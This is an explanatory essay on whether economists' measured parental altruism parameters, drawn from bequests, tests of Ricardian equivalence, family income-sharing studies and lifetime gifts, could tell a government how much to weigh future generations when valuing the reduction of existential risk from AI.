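# Do measured intergenerational altruism parameters tell us how societies value long-run AI outcomes?

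## What an altruism parameter is, and how it could be used to value the future

In economics, an altruism parameter is the weight a person puts on a child's wellbeing relative to their own. A weight of 1 means equal concern, and 0 means none. Economists can't observe this weight directly, so they infer it from how much parents leave when they die, how much they give while still alive (an inter vivos transfer), how many children they have, and whether they save more when the government borrows money that their children will have to repay.

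The number could also help a government decide how much to spend on reducing the risk from advanced AI, which some researchers think could cause human extinction. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives part of the answer. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agencies estimate what people would pay to cut their own risk of dying by a small amount, often around 1 in 10,000. Agencies can ask people directly (stated preferences) or look at what they pay for smoke alarms and what extra wage they want for dangerous work (revealed preferences). If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life.

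The method prices the lives of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and no agency can ask them what they would pay to avoid that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives future generations a separate term and notes that setting its size raises "complicated philosophical issues", while Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weight the future with a yearly discount rate. Family behaviour might help estimate the missing value, because parents give up a good deal for people who will outlive them, and the size of that sacrifice may show how much people alive today value the future.

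### One weight, many generations

A bequest goes to a child, and the future in question may run for thousands of years. What connects them is the dynastic utility function:

U(t) = u(c(t)) + βU(t+1)

Here c(t) is generation t's consumption, u(c(t)) is the wellbeing ("utility") it gets from that consumption, and U(t) is its total wellbeing. The generational weight β is how much generation t values the next generation's total wellbeing, which already includes that generation's concern for the one after it.

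In a simple example, a family line ends after three generations, each generation gets 10 units of wellbeing from its own consumption, and β is 0.5. The grandchild has no descendants to care about, so its total wellbeing is 10. The child's total is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The parent's is 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5, or 10 + 5 + 2.5. The parent therefore gives the grandchild's wellbeing a weight of 0.25, despite caring directly only about the child. If the line continues, the great-grandchild's wellbeing gets a weight of 0.125, and that of a descendant n generations away gets βⁿ. Groth's lecture notes *Bequests and the modified golden rule* (2016) describe the result as a family that behaves like a single agent with an infinite horizon. Barro's *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974) bases an argument about public debt on this chain of concern between generations.

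Small differences in β grow very large down the line. If every generation has the same wellbeing, the combined weight on all descendants comes to β/(1 − β):

| β | Weight on grandchildren | Weight on the tenth generation | Weight on all descendants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.000006 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 19 |

A planner who took these numbers at face value would value all future generations together as much as the present one if β were 0.5, and nineteen times as much if β were 0.95. If β were 1, the total would be infinite. Groth assumes that β is below 1. Whether this holds depends on family size, because β in the model is the weight on each child multiplied by the number of children per parent. With two children per parent, a weight of 0.6 per child gives a β of 1.2.

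The chain also depends on what the parent cares about. *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden, 2024) gives a simple example in which parents value only their own consumption and their children's. In the three-generation family above, such a parent's total would be 10 + 5 = 15, with nothing added for the grandchild. This parent might still be as generous to their child as the parent in the earlier calculation.

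### From a bequest to a number

To convert a sum of money into a weight, economists need an assumption about how money affects people's wellbeing. Marginal utility is the wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. The curvature of utility describes how fast it falls, and economists usually measure it by the elasticity of marginal utility. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them if the elasticity is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the elasticity is 2. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for officials who appraise public projects, uses 1, and Jones uses 2.

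In Groth's model an altruistic parent goes on giving until the last pound does as much good, by the parent's own lights, in the child's hands as in the parent's. For a parent with one child, consuming at the same time, the condition is

marginal utility of the parent = α × marginal utility of the child

where α is the same-date weight, the altruism parameter with no discount for the child's consumption coming later. Suppose that after the gift the parent lives on £40,000 a year and the child on £20,000. With an elasticity of 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to the child, and the parent has nevertheless stopped giving, so α must be 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the pound is worth four times as much to the child, and α must be 0.25. The family and the gift are the same in both calculations. An economist who reports an altruism parameter has therefore also taken a position on curvature.

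A parent who leaves nothing gives an economist less information about α. Suppose the child lives on £60,000 and the parent on £40,000, again with an elasticity of 1. An extra pound now does more for the parent, so even a parent who cared equally about both would keep it. Such a parent might want to take money from the child, but the law does not let parents bequeath their debts, so the bequest stops at zero. The economist can conclude only that α is no higher than 1.5.

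In most of these models, curvature also determines how willing people are to shift consumption between periods of their own lives. Córdoba and Ripoll (2018) point out that standard dynastic models use one parameter for both trades across time and trades between parent and child, and they build a version that separates the two. A person could easily mind a poor decade in their own life more than a gap between their living standard and their daughter's, or the reverse.

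### Time and the discount rate

The same-date weight α does not account for the passage of time. Pure time preference means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. Groth splits the generational weight β into two factors, α for unselfishness and another for delay. If a generation lasts 30 years and pure time preference is 1% a year, the delay factor is about 0.74. A parent with an α of 0.8 then has a β of 0.8 × 0.74, or about 0.59. A parent with an α of 1, who cares about the child exactly as much as about themselves, still has a β of 0.74.

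Eden converts β into a generational discount rate, 1/β − 1. For a β of 0.59, that is close to 70% per generation, or about 1.75% a year. Expressed this way, a family's concern for its descendants starts to resemble the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which governments mark down future benefits when comparing them with present costs.

The resemblance can mislead, because a social discount rate combines several components. It is usually calculated with the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, η is the elasticity of marginal utility and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The product ηg is the wealth effect, which reflects the idea that an extra pound will benefit people less if they are richer. HM Treasury sets pure time preference at 0.5%, adds 1% for the risk of catastrophes that project appraisals normally leave out, and adds a wealth effect of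 1.0 × 2%, for a total of 3.5% a year. At that rate, £100 of benefit thirty years away counts as about £36 today. For effects on health and life, the Treasury drops the wealth effect and uses 1.5%, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. At that lower rate, £100 of benefit thirty years away counts as about £64.

An altruism parameter weights wellbeing, so it is comparable to the 0.5% component of the Treasury's discount rate, or to 1.5% if the allowance for catastrophe is included. Comparing β with the full 3.5% would confuse how much a parent cares about a child with how rich the child will be.

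*Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* notes that a constant discount rate applied without a time limit leaves almost no weight on far centuries. Even at 1% a year, wellbeing a thousand years away counts for about 1/21,000 as much as wellbeing today. The Treasury already lowers its rate in stages after year 30, and for projects that run beyond 50 years it asks officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommends replacing the set rate with an explicit analysis of welfare beyond about 125 years. Such an analysis needs weights for later generations, and a measured β is one possible source.

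### Why people leave money behind

All of this assumes that parents give because they care how their children fare. Economists call this motive altruism, or pure altruism when they want to exclude other motives. It is the motive that the dynastic utility function describes. At least three other motives or circumstances can produce the same inheritance.

Warm glow is satisfaction from the act of giving, whatever the gift does for the recipient. *Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni, 1989) developed the idea for both charity and transfers within families, and allowed one person to be motivated by both altruism and warm glow. In an exchange, the parent gives or promises money in return for something, such as visits, care in old age or good behaviour. Accidental bequests need no motive towards the child. People do not know how long they will live, so they keep savings and often die before spending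 them. Annuities, contracts that pay an income until death, would remove much of the need for these savings, but the market for them is incomplete. Groth adds that some people hold on to wealth for the power and prestige it brings, and their heirs get what is left.

A parent can leave a £300,000 house to a daughter for any of these reasons, and the will looks the same. But parents with different motives respond differently when circumstances change. If the daughter comes into money of her own, a purely altruistic parent has reason to leave her less, whereas a parent who enjoys giving for its own sake has no such reason. A parent who was paying for visits may have to offer more, because the daughter now needs the money less.

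### The inference in five steps

To go from family behaviour to the sum a government should spend on humanity's survival, someone has to accept five claims.

1. Behaviour reveals a parental weight. From bequests, gifts, saving or family size, an economist can recover how much parents care about their children's wellbeing, with other motives and other assumptions properly separated out.
2. The weight extends down the line. Parents care about their children's total wellbeing, including the children's concern for children of their own, so that a weight on one generation implies a weight on every later one. This is dynastic altruism.
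3. The weight covers the existence of descendants as well as their consumption. A bequest makes an heir richer. Preventing extinction settles whether there are any heirs.
4. Private weights add up to a collective valuation. Each family's concern for its own line has to yield a society's concern for the human future as a whole, most of which, from any one family's point of view, consists of other people's descendants. Concern for those descendants is cross-dynastic altruism, and a will that names only the testator's own children contains no direct measure of it.
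5. That valuation should guide policy. The government ought to give future people weight because, and to the extent that, people today care about them. Eden contrasts this position with the view that future people deserve consideration in their own right, however much or little their ancestors care.

Each of these claims can be true or false separately. If an economist measured β correctly in families whose concern stops at the grandchildren, the first claim would be true and the second false. Parents might care about all future generations of their family and still see making descendants better off as different from making sure that there are some. The fifth claim, unlike the others, concerns what a government ought to do, so data on wills cannot establish it, though someone who rejects it may still accept β as an accurate description of families. If one of the early claims is false, that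 would not show that people are indifferent to the human future, since they may value it in ways that don't involve inheritance.

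## Tests of whether families offset government debt

When a government cuts taxes and borrows to cover the gap, some of the later taxes fall on people who are now children or not yet born. Parents who care about them can offset this by saving the tax cut and leaving it to their heirs. Ricardian equivalence is the proposition that people save a debt-financed tax cut to meet the later taxes, so their spending stays the same. David Ricardo worked out the arithmetic in 1820 but doubted that taxpayers behaved that way. Barro revived the idea in 1974.

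### A tax cut that the next generation repays

Suppose the government gives a parent a $1,000 tax cut, borrows the money at 3% a year, and taxes the parent's only child to repay the whole debt thirty years later. By then the debt has grown to about $2,427. The parent can put the $1,000 into bonds that also pay 3% and leave them to the child, who inherits an extra $2,427 and uses it to pay the tax. Both then consume what they would have without the tax cut.

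Before the tax cut, the parent had divided the family's resources in the way they thought best. The tax cut moves $1,000 from the child to the parent without changing the total, so the parent moves it back. Barro showed that this holds even if the parent dies before the tax arrives, as long as a chain of transfers connects the generations. The transfers can run in either direction. A daughter who supports her elderly father could respond to his tax cut by giving him $1,000 less.

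How much a parent cares about their child hardly affects whether the family offsets government debt, as long as the parent cares enough to leave a bequest. For example, a parent might have $300,000 and a child who will earn $100,000, both in present value. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, the parent wants the child's consumption to equal α times their own, where α is the weight the parent puts on the child's utility relative to their own.

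| Same-date weight α | Bequest before the tax cut | Bequest after it | Change in parent's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $33,333 | $34,333 | $0 |
| 0.35 | $3,704 | $4,704 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $0 | $0 | +$1,000 |

The first three parents respond identically, even though they differ almost threefold in how much they care about the child. An economist who saw every family in a country offset its tax cut dollar for dollar could conclude that α was high enough for bequests to occur (above one third, for families with these incomes), but not whether it was 0.35 or 1. The result would still be informative about motives, since a parent who gives for the warm glow has no particular reason to match a tax on the heir.

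The fourth parent spends the whole tax cut. An economist couldn't conclude from this alone that the parent cares little about their children, because devoted parents with richer children may also leave no bequest.

Offsetting would not show that parents' concern extends beyond their children either. The dynastic utility function assumes that parents value their children's total wellbeing, but Bernheim (1987) notes in the survey *Ricardian Equivalence* that the proposition also holds if parents value only what their children consume.

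### What else has to hold

The first of Bernheim's seven conditions, altruistic transfers, is already hard to meet. Childless taxpayers have no heir to compensate. Some people have nothing to leave. Bernheim cites two studies in which roughly 20% of people reached retirement with essentially no property or savings, though he warns that survey answers about wealth are unreliable. The transfers also have to happen when the child is old enough to plan and borrow. In Bernheim's example, the government raises a father's taxes now and promises his ten-year-old an equal tax cut in thirty years. The father can't respond by spending less on the child's food, because the child can't borrow against the future tax cut to buy meals. The money parents spend raising young children therefore doesn't offset public debt.

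The other conditions have little to do with altruism. People must be able to borrow freely, because someone who has been refused a loan will spend a tax cut as they would have spent the loan. They must foresee the later taxes, and those taxes must not shift the burden from one family to another within the same generation. The taxes must be lump-sum, meaning that the amount owed does not depend on how much people work or save. A cut in the tax on interest, for instance, changes the reward for saving as well as when people pay. Finally, the government must be unable to create wealth by rolling over its debt forever, and the option of borrowing must not change how much it spends.

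### National spending and deficits

Most tests use national statistics to estimate how much private consumption changes when the deficit rises, holding government spending and other influences constant. Under full equivalence, consumption would not change. Bernheim reviewed about a dozen studies, nearly all using annual American data, and concluded that each dollar of deficit raised consumer spending by between 20 and 50 cents. The main exception was a 1983 study by Roger Kormendi, which supported equivalence. Bernheim distrusted it partly because it also implied that people eventually spend only about 30 cents of each extra dollar of income, and he thought 80 or 90 cents more likely.

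These figures are evidence against equivalence, but we can learn very little from them about altruism. People who have no interest in their heirs, can borrow freely and plan ahead would spread a tax cut over the rest of their lives if others will repay the debt. Bernheim estimates that this would raise their short-run spending by about five cents per dollar of tax cut, whereas people altruistic enough to leave a bequest would not raise their spending at all. He doubts that national data can distinguish these two cases, and the measured 20 to 50 cents is well above both predictions. Borrowing limits could account for much of the gap. Bernheim cites a calculation by Glenn Hubbard and Kenneth Judd that if a fifth of the population could not borrow, a dollar of tax cut would raise consumption by about 25 cents.

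Altruism should matter more over decades, because if parents don't offset the debt, the small annual increases in spending accumulate and the next generation inherits less capital. Bernheim cites simulations in which the long-run loss of capital is enormous even though the early effect on spending is trivial. He found few if any studies that tried to measure the long-run effect directly.

The short-run estimates also have problems. When consumers spend more for some unrelated reason, incomes rise, which raises tax revenue and shrinks the deficit. That pattern can hide a real effect of deficits on spending and make equivalence look truer than it is. People who saw a deficit coming may also have adjusted their spending before it arrived, so some researchers try to isolate the unexpected part of deficits with a statistical forecast based on past data. Bernheim added the government's published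 deficit forecasts to two such models and found that they accounted for more than half of what the models had treated as unexpected.

Comparisons between countries avoid some of these difficulties. Bernheim first compared average deficits and consumption across as many as 39 countries from 1972 to 1983. The estimated effect was implausibly large, with consumption rising by more than a dollar per dollar of deficit in some versions. This may be because countries whose governments spend freely also tend to have citizens who do. He then looked at how 23 countries changed between the first and second halves of the period, which removes the influence of lasting national differences. The effect fell to between 30 and 50 cents per dollar, and it was not statistically significant when he also accounted for the stock of government debt.

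The United States in the 1980s came closer to an experiment, with large deficits following tax cuts and higher military spending. Equivalence predicts that private saving should have risen in response to the tax cuts. Instead, net private saving fell from about 8.6% of national output in 1976–80 to 7.5% in 1981–86, while consumption rose from 63% to 64.7%. Defenders of equivalence can reply that Americans spent more because they had become more confident about their future incomes. Bernheim concedes that confidence may have risen, but he still finds the contrast with the 1970s highly suggestive.

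Stanley (1998), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, statistically combined the results of 28 studies in a meta-analysis. He started with 110 references from an economics database, kept those that claimed to test equivalence and reported a test statistic, and counted each study once however many tests it contained. Because the studies used different statistical tests, he converted their results to a common scale, where the expected value is zero if equivalence holds and larger positive numbers are stronger evidence against it. The combined results strongly rejected equivalence. Studies with more data and better statistical specifications were more likely to reject it, so the result is hard to blame on poor research.

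The common scale measures the strength of the evidence against exact equivalence, so a large enough dataset can reject equivalence even if it is only slightly wrong. Barro later defended equivalence as an approximation. In a 1989 passage that Stanley quotes, he accepts that it is easy to find theoretical reasons why strict equivalence fails, but argues that equivalence may still be a useful guide to the main effects of fiscal policy. The dispute matters little for measuring altruism, because an approximate offset would be as compatible with an α of 0.35 as with an α of 1.

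### Tax cuts people knew about, and laboratory tests

A tax cut or rebate that people know about in advance gives a cleaner test of how they plan. A household that plans ahead and can borrow should adjust its spending when it hears the news, so a jump in spending when the money arrives suggests borrowing limits or short-sightedness. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers looked for such a jump in American data from 1970 to 1986, using tax cuts that took effect in a later year than they became law. Bernheim reports that their estimate was very large but imprecise. Even a precise estimate would have been weak evidence about parents and children, because someone who spends a rebate as soon as it arrives may be short of cash, and if the government repays the debt within a few years, the same taxpayer will bear most of the cost.

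Laboratory experiments can remove borrowing limits and uncertainty about who will pay. Thomas Meissner and Davud Rostam-Afschar ran one in 2014 that met all the conditions for Ricardian equivalence, and their subjects' spending still depended on the timing of taxes. The subjects were planning over a simulated lifetime with no heirs, so their mistakes had nothing to do with altruism. This suggests that a devoted parent might also fail to save a tax cut.

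### Whether relatives share their resources

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1992), in *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?*, tested the altruism model without relying on government debt. If parents adjust their transfers as the model assumes, each household's consumption depends on the family's total resources and not on which relative earns the money. If a son loses $5,000 of income and his mother gains $5,000, she should give him $5,000 more, and both should consume as much as before.

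The data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home, so researchers can match parents with their adult children. The test compares households within the same extended family, which removes the effect of the family's combined resources. If relatives fully pooled those resources, a household's own income would not affect its consumption. But a household with 1% more income spent 0.24% more on food. The figure was 0.29% when the comparison was not limited to relatives, so comparing within families removed only a small part of the link between income and spending.

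*Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (1989), an earlier version of the study, addressed the possibility that the model failed because many families had no transfers to adjust, like the fourth parent in the table above. It looked separately at rich parents with poor children, the families in which an altruistic parent would be most likely to give, and the model failed there too.

The original study could measure only spending on food, which people cut back less readily than other things. Choi, McGarry and Schoeni (2016), in *Consumption and the extended family*, repeated the test with data from 1999 to 2011, when the survey covered far more kinds of spending. They again got 0.24% for food, and about 0.41% for the broadest measure of consumption, which was available from 2005. When they compared changes over two years, which removes permanent differences between households, a 1%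 rise in a household's own income went with a 0.13% rise in total consumption. If altruistic families shared fully, each of these figures would be zero.

Choi and colleagues did find that relatives' income affected a household's total consumption, with an estimated effect about a sixth as large as that of the household's own income. This could reflect partial sharing, or it could arise because people with prosperous relatives expect to earn more themselves. Altonji and colleagues had tried to allow for the latter possibility in the original study, and found at most a modest effect of relatives' income. In a later study of gifts, *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997) estimated that moving a dollar from a child to the parents raised the parents' gift by less than 13 cents.

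This is better evidence about altruism than the deficit studies, because it doesn't depend on whether people understand government budgets. It is strong evidence against the model in which families pool their resources completely. But it still doesn't measure the weight parents place on their children's welfare, because parents might care a great deal and hold back money because they can't see how much their children earn, or because they worry that reliable support would discourage the children from working.

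### What happens when families intermarry

Barro's argument treats each family as a single line from parent to child, but children have two sets of grandparents, so marriage connects these lines. In *Is Everything Neutral?* (1986; journal version 1988), Bernheim and Bagwell examined how these connections affect the dynastic model.

Suppose the Smiths' son is married to the Joneses' daughter, and both sets of parents give the couple money. The government takes $500 from the Smiths and gives it to the Joneses. If the Smiths then give the couple $500 less and the Joneses give $500 more, the couple receives the same total and everyone consumes what they did before. The transfer has no effect, even though the two households are not related by blood, for the same reason that Barro's tax cut had none.

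The Smiths have another child, whose marriage links them to a third family. If every couple has two children and all of them marry, each couple is linked to 2 other couples through its children's marriages, up to 10 when grandchildren's marriages are included, and up to 42 when great-grandchildren's are too. Using results on random networks, Bernheim and Bagwell estimated that in a generation of 25 million couples, links through children alone would connect more than 86% of couples in a single network. Adding links through grandchildren would leave only about 1,100 couples outside it.

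If transfers flow along all these links, almost no economic policy has any effect. Redistribution from rich to poor fails because private transfers reverse it. A tax on wages no longer discourages work, because the revenue returns to the worker through the network. Prices have no effect either, since a lower wage is equivalent to a tax on the worker that the government pays to the employer. People would also be indifferent between winning $1,000 in a lottery and hearing that a sibling has won it. Bernheim and Bagwell did not believe these implications, and took them as a reason to reject the dynastic model and the policy conclusions that rest on it, including Ricardian equivalence.

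The model's implications also undermine its assumption that giving connects the whole population. If a parent leaves a daughter a larger bequest, others give her less, so the benefit spreads across the whole network and her own consumption hardly changes. A parent who foresaw this would have little reason to leave her anything, and once enough parents stopped giving, the network would break up.

One reply is that the model, like any approximation, may work for some questions and not others. Offsetting a debt that the next generation will repay seems to need only the link from parent to child, whereas making all redistribution irrelevant needs long chains through strangers. People may understand the link to their children and ignore the longer chains. Bernheim and Bagwell answer that even the link from parent to child involves the in-laws. Suppose the government gives every couple $10 today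 and takes $10 from every couple in the next generation, with no interest. A couple with two married children gains $10, while its children's households lose $20 between them. To offset the policy correctly, the couple must rely on the two sets of in-laws to cover the other $10, and each of those couples faces the same problem with the in-laws of its other child.

Bernheim and Bagwell's calculation assumes that any couple is equally likely to be linked with any other. Laitner (1991), in *Modeling Marital Connections among Family Lines*, instead modelled people who choose their spouses deliberately, and found that they tend to marry people like themselves. The results of every version of his model weighed against the conclusion that redistribution between families has no effect. If wealthy families mostly marry into other wealthy families, few marriages connect the rich with the poor. Bernheim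 and Bagwell had expected even a few such marriages to be enough for that conclusion to hold, though they admitted that a couple who were the only link between two groups could not handle all the transfers between them. Laitner's analysis also suggests that economists may be able to keep using models in which each child has one parent. That would answer the intermarriage objection to the dynastic utility function, but the evidence that relatives do not fully share their resources would still count against the function.

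## What bequests and gifts reveal about motives

A gift reflects what an altruism parameter is meant to measure more directly than a family's response to debt or lost income does, because the parent chose the amount and could have kept the money.

### From a gift to a weight

Suppose a parent has income e_p, a child has income e_k, and the parent gives the child t. The parent then consumes e_p − t and the child consumes e_k + t. In the usual form of the utility function, an extra dollar is worth c^(−σ) to someone who consumes c, where σ is the curvature of utility. The condition for the parent to stop giving then becomes (e_p − t)^(−σ) = α(e_k + t)^(−σ). Hennessy (2024), in *Parental Altruism and Transfers*, rearranges this condition to get the weight:

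α = ((e_k + t) / (e_p − t))^σ

In *Testing Parental Altruism*, McGarry (2000) gives the example of a parent with $200 and a child with $50. The parent gives the child $50, which leaves the parent with $150 and the child with $100. The child ends up with two thirds of what the parent has, so α is 0.67 if σ is 1 and 0.44 if σ is 2.

Unequal living costs change the estimate of α. Hennessy considers a parent who owns a home in a cheap area and a child who rents in an expensive one. If $20 of the child's $100 goes on unavoidable rent, the child has $80 left compared with the parent's $150, and α with σ = 1 is 0.53. An economist who did not know about the rent would overestimate how much this parent cares about the child.

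### Parents who give nothing

The formula works only for parents who give something. A gift of zero fits every weight up to (e_k/e_p)^σ.

| Child's income relative to parent's | Highest α consistent with no gift, σ = 1 | Highest α consistent with no gift, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 |

If the child is 1.5 times as rich and σ is 2, a parent who cares twice as much about the child as about themselves still gives nothing. Economic growth puts many families in this position. At 2% a year, people thirty years from now will be about 1.8 times as rich as people today. If advanced AI raised growth to 8% a year, they would be ten times as rich, and with σ = 2 only a parent who cared more than 100 times as much about the child as about themselves would give anything.

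The table compares parent and child at the same moment, but money left to heirs can earn interest first, which makes saving for them more attractive. If savings also earned 8% a year, each dollar would reach the heirs as ten dollars, and the weight needed to prompt a bequest would fall from 100 to 10, still far more than equal concern. In such an economy, devoted and indifferent parents would both plan to leave nothing, so an economist could not tell them apart by their wills.

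### Moving a dollar from child to parent

Altruistic parents who do give should adjust their gifts to fully offset a shift of income within the family. If a dollar moved from McGarry's parent to the child, leaving them with $199 and $51, the gift would fall from $50 to $49, and moving a dollar the other way would raise it to $51.

As with government debt, the size of α does not affect this prediction, but it does affect how the gift responds to each income separately. With the numbers above, an extra dollar for the parent raises the gift by 40 cents, and a dollar lost by the child raises it by 60 cents. For a parent with equal concern, each change would raise it by 50 cents.

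In the tests of income-sharing, the measured increase was less than 13 cents. Altonji and colleagues looked only at parents who were already giving, so the zero-gift problem does not explain the shortfall. Their altruism model also included uncertainty and limits on borrowing, and their method allowed for differences in altruism between families.

McGarry replied that Altonji and colleagues still expected too large a response from altruistic parents. A parent who sees a son's pay fall may conclude that he will earn less in later years too. The parent then wants to give more now but also save more for future gifts, so the current gift rises by less than a dollar. It rises by the full dollar only if this year's income does not help predict later income. Altonji and colleagues had tried to hold expected future income constant by estimating each child's long-run income, but McGarry doubts that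 a researcher can predict it as well as a parent can.

McGarry's argument explains why the gift should rise by less than a dollar, but probably not why it rises by only 13 cents. Suppose a parent who cares equally about their own consumption and their child's gains $1 this year, while the child loses $1 this year and will certainly lose another $1 next year. The family is $1 worse off, and the parent spreads that loss equally over both people's consumption in both years. The child's consumption this year therefore falls by 25 cents although their income fell by a dollar, so the gift rises by 75 cents. If the loss recurs for many years, the gift still rises by more than 50 cents. Parents who are also saving for their own old age would give less, but they would have to save a large share of the money to reduce the increase to 13 cents.

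Some evidence suggests that parents learn from their children's past income. McGarry used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviewed Americans in their fifties and early sixties in 1992 and again in 1994. A child in the highest income group in 1994 was 8.3 percentage points less likely to receive a gift that year than one in the lowest group. The child's income in 1992 mattered almost as much, with a gap of 7 points. Gifts were also irregular, since about 13% of children received at least $500 in any one survey but only 5.5% received that much in both.

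McGarry followed the same children over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability or need, and found that gifts still rose when a child's income fell, but only slightly. Moving from an income above $25,000 to one below $10,000 raised the expected gift by $145, or less than one cent for each dollar of lost income.

Larger gifts to poorer children do not prove altruism either, because parents who are paying for help might also give this way. If a daughter's wage rises, her time becomes more expensive. Her parents then buy less of her help at a higher price, so their total payment can go up or down. Economists had relied on the dollar-for-dollar prediction to tell the two motives apart, and McGarry concluded that without it their ability to do so was severely limited.

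### How much of a lifetime's income reaches adult children

Year-to-year gifts leave out what parents pass on later. In *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children* (2007), Altonji and Villanueva estimated how much of an extra dollar of parents' lifetime resources goes to their adult children. They inferred bequests from wealth late in life and used mortality rates to work out when the money would pass. They estimated that parents leave 2 to 3 cents of the dollar at death and give about 3 cents while alive. The figure for gifts is not very firm, since it was about 2 cents in the paper's 2003 version and about 1 cent in another of their drafts.

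If all parents were giving and the transfer condition held, these figures would imply very little altruism. A parent who cared about their only child as much as themselves would pass on 50 cents of an extra dollar. Passing on 5.5 cents implies an α of about 0.06 with σ = 1, or 0.003 with σ = 2.

That would be a bad estimate because the average includes parents at the zero-gift limit, who might pass on none of an extra dollar however much they cared. It also leaves out most of what parents spend on their children. Altonji and Villanueva estimate very roughly that parents spend about five times as much of an extra dollar on children under 18 and on college. Adding this brings the total to about a third of the dollar, and the same arithmetic gives an α of about 0.5 with σ = 1. Bequests alone can't establish the weight, because it depends so heavily on whether the economist counts school and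 college.

### Equal inheritances and unequal gifts

Comparing siblings removes many differences between families, because the same parents are deciding for each child. An altruistic parent with a rich child and a poor one should give more to the poor one. Parents often do this with gifts during their lifetimes, but not with bequests. Mark Wilhelm found in American tax records that parents divided their estates about equally almost 90% of the time.

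McGarry (1999), in *Inter vivos transfers and intended bequests*, argues that altruism could produce both patterns. A son who can't pay his rent and can't borrow needs money now, so gifts follow current income. A bequest has to last the rest of his life, so it should follow his long-run income, which his parents can only estimate. One bad year changes that estimate only slightly, so the bequest barely changes. In the data, parents who planned unequal bequests tended to have children with different levels of schooling, a rough guide to long-run income. McGarry's argument helps explain why a temporary loss of income doesn't affect bequests, but it is less convincing for siblings whose incomes have differed for decades.

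Other explanations drop the assumption that parents divide their estates according to need. Parents may dislike treating their children unequally, or may worry about how the children will interpret it. Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov proposed in 2003 that children read the division of an estate as a sign of how much their parents loved each of them. A parent might then divide the estate equally to avoid hurting the richer child, even if the poorer one needed the money more.

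The largest recent test, *Of Love and Other Motives* (Alessie, Angelini and Suari-Andreu, 2026), uses records for the whole Dutch population from 2007 to 2021. It links tax returns to family relationships and to the wealth of parents and children. Parents had divided 72% of the 589,693 observed inheritances in exactly equal amounts. A child in the wealthiest quarter of the population inherited only about 1% more than a sibling in the poorest quarter.

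Gifts followed a different pattern. Among children whose parents lived together, those in the wealthiest quarter were 51% more likely to receive a gift in a given year than those in the poorest quarter, largely because rich children tend to have rich parents. Within the same family, however, the wealthiest were 26% less likely to receive one than their poorest siblings. Comparing only unrelated people would therefore wrongly suggest that Dutch parents favour their richer children.

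The reversal is good evidence that parents respond to need, which warm glow alone would not predict. But when siblings both received gifts in the same year, the wealthiest and poorest got amounts that differed by only about 3%. Taxes may also explain part of the pattern, because Dutch parents could make a large one-off tax-free gift towards a home or education, and children who have not yet bought a home often have less wealth than siblings who have. Gifts peaked in 2014, when the exemption had temporarily doubled to €100,000.

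Equal inheritances are harder to interpret. Alessie and colleagues compared sudden deaths with expected ones, since a parent who expects to die has more time to arrange an unequal division. They found no real difference and take this as a sign that parents divide equally on purpose. Each child can legally claim half of an equal share, but that leaves parents a good deal of room to divide unequally. Equal division fits both warm glow and following a social norm, and Alessie and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

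A more basic limit of sibling comparisons is that they show how parents weigh one child's needs against another's, whereas the altruism parameter α measures how parents weigh a child's welfare against their own. A parent who gives each child 1% of their wealth and a parent who gives each child 40% both treat their children equally, so comparing siblings would not distinguish them.

### Bequests as payment

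Economists call a bequest strategic when a parent offers it in exchange for a service from an heir, a term that comes from a 1985 paper by Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers. The size of such a bequest depends on the price of the service as well as on any affection the parent feels.

Alessie and colleagues looked for such payments by testing whether daughters and children who lived near their parents received more money, since Dutch survey data show that both groups provide more care. Sons and daughters inherited almost identical amounts. Children in the same neighbourhood as their parent inherited about 3% more than siblings in other municipalities, and gifts showed no consistent advantage. This evidence is indirect because the records don't show how much care each child gave, and a parent may reward a distant son who telephones every day.

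The Netherlands may also be an unusually poor place to look for strategic bequests. Its public system pays for much long-term care, so parents have less reason to buy care from their children. Several American studies have found patterns of giving that fit an exchange motive. In the United States, more than a third of parents with wills plan to divide their estates unequally, and those with stepchildren or weak relationships with some of their children are especially likely to do so. Those plans may reflect differences in closeness as well as exchange.

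### Saving for heirs or for old age

Some bequests are accidental, because people save for a long life or years of care and die before spending all the money. An early way to separate accidental from intended bequests was to compare people with and without children. If parents were saving for their children, they should spend their wealth more slowly than childless people. Michael Hurd found little difference in 1989, and De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021) also found little in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, which used data on Americans aged 70 and over.

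Childless people can also want to leave money to a niece, a friend or a charity. In *To Leave or Not To Leave* (2007), Kopczuk and Lupton therefore used a model to infer who had a bequest motive instead of assuming that only parents did. They estimated that about three quarters of elderly single people had one, and that those households spent about 25% less on consumption. They also estimated that about four fifths of the wealth of all elderly single people would eventually go to heirs, roughly half of it because of a bequest motive.

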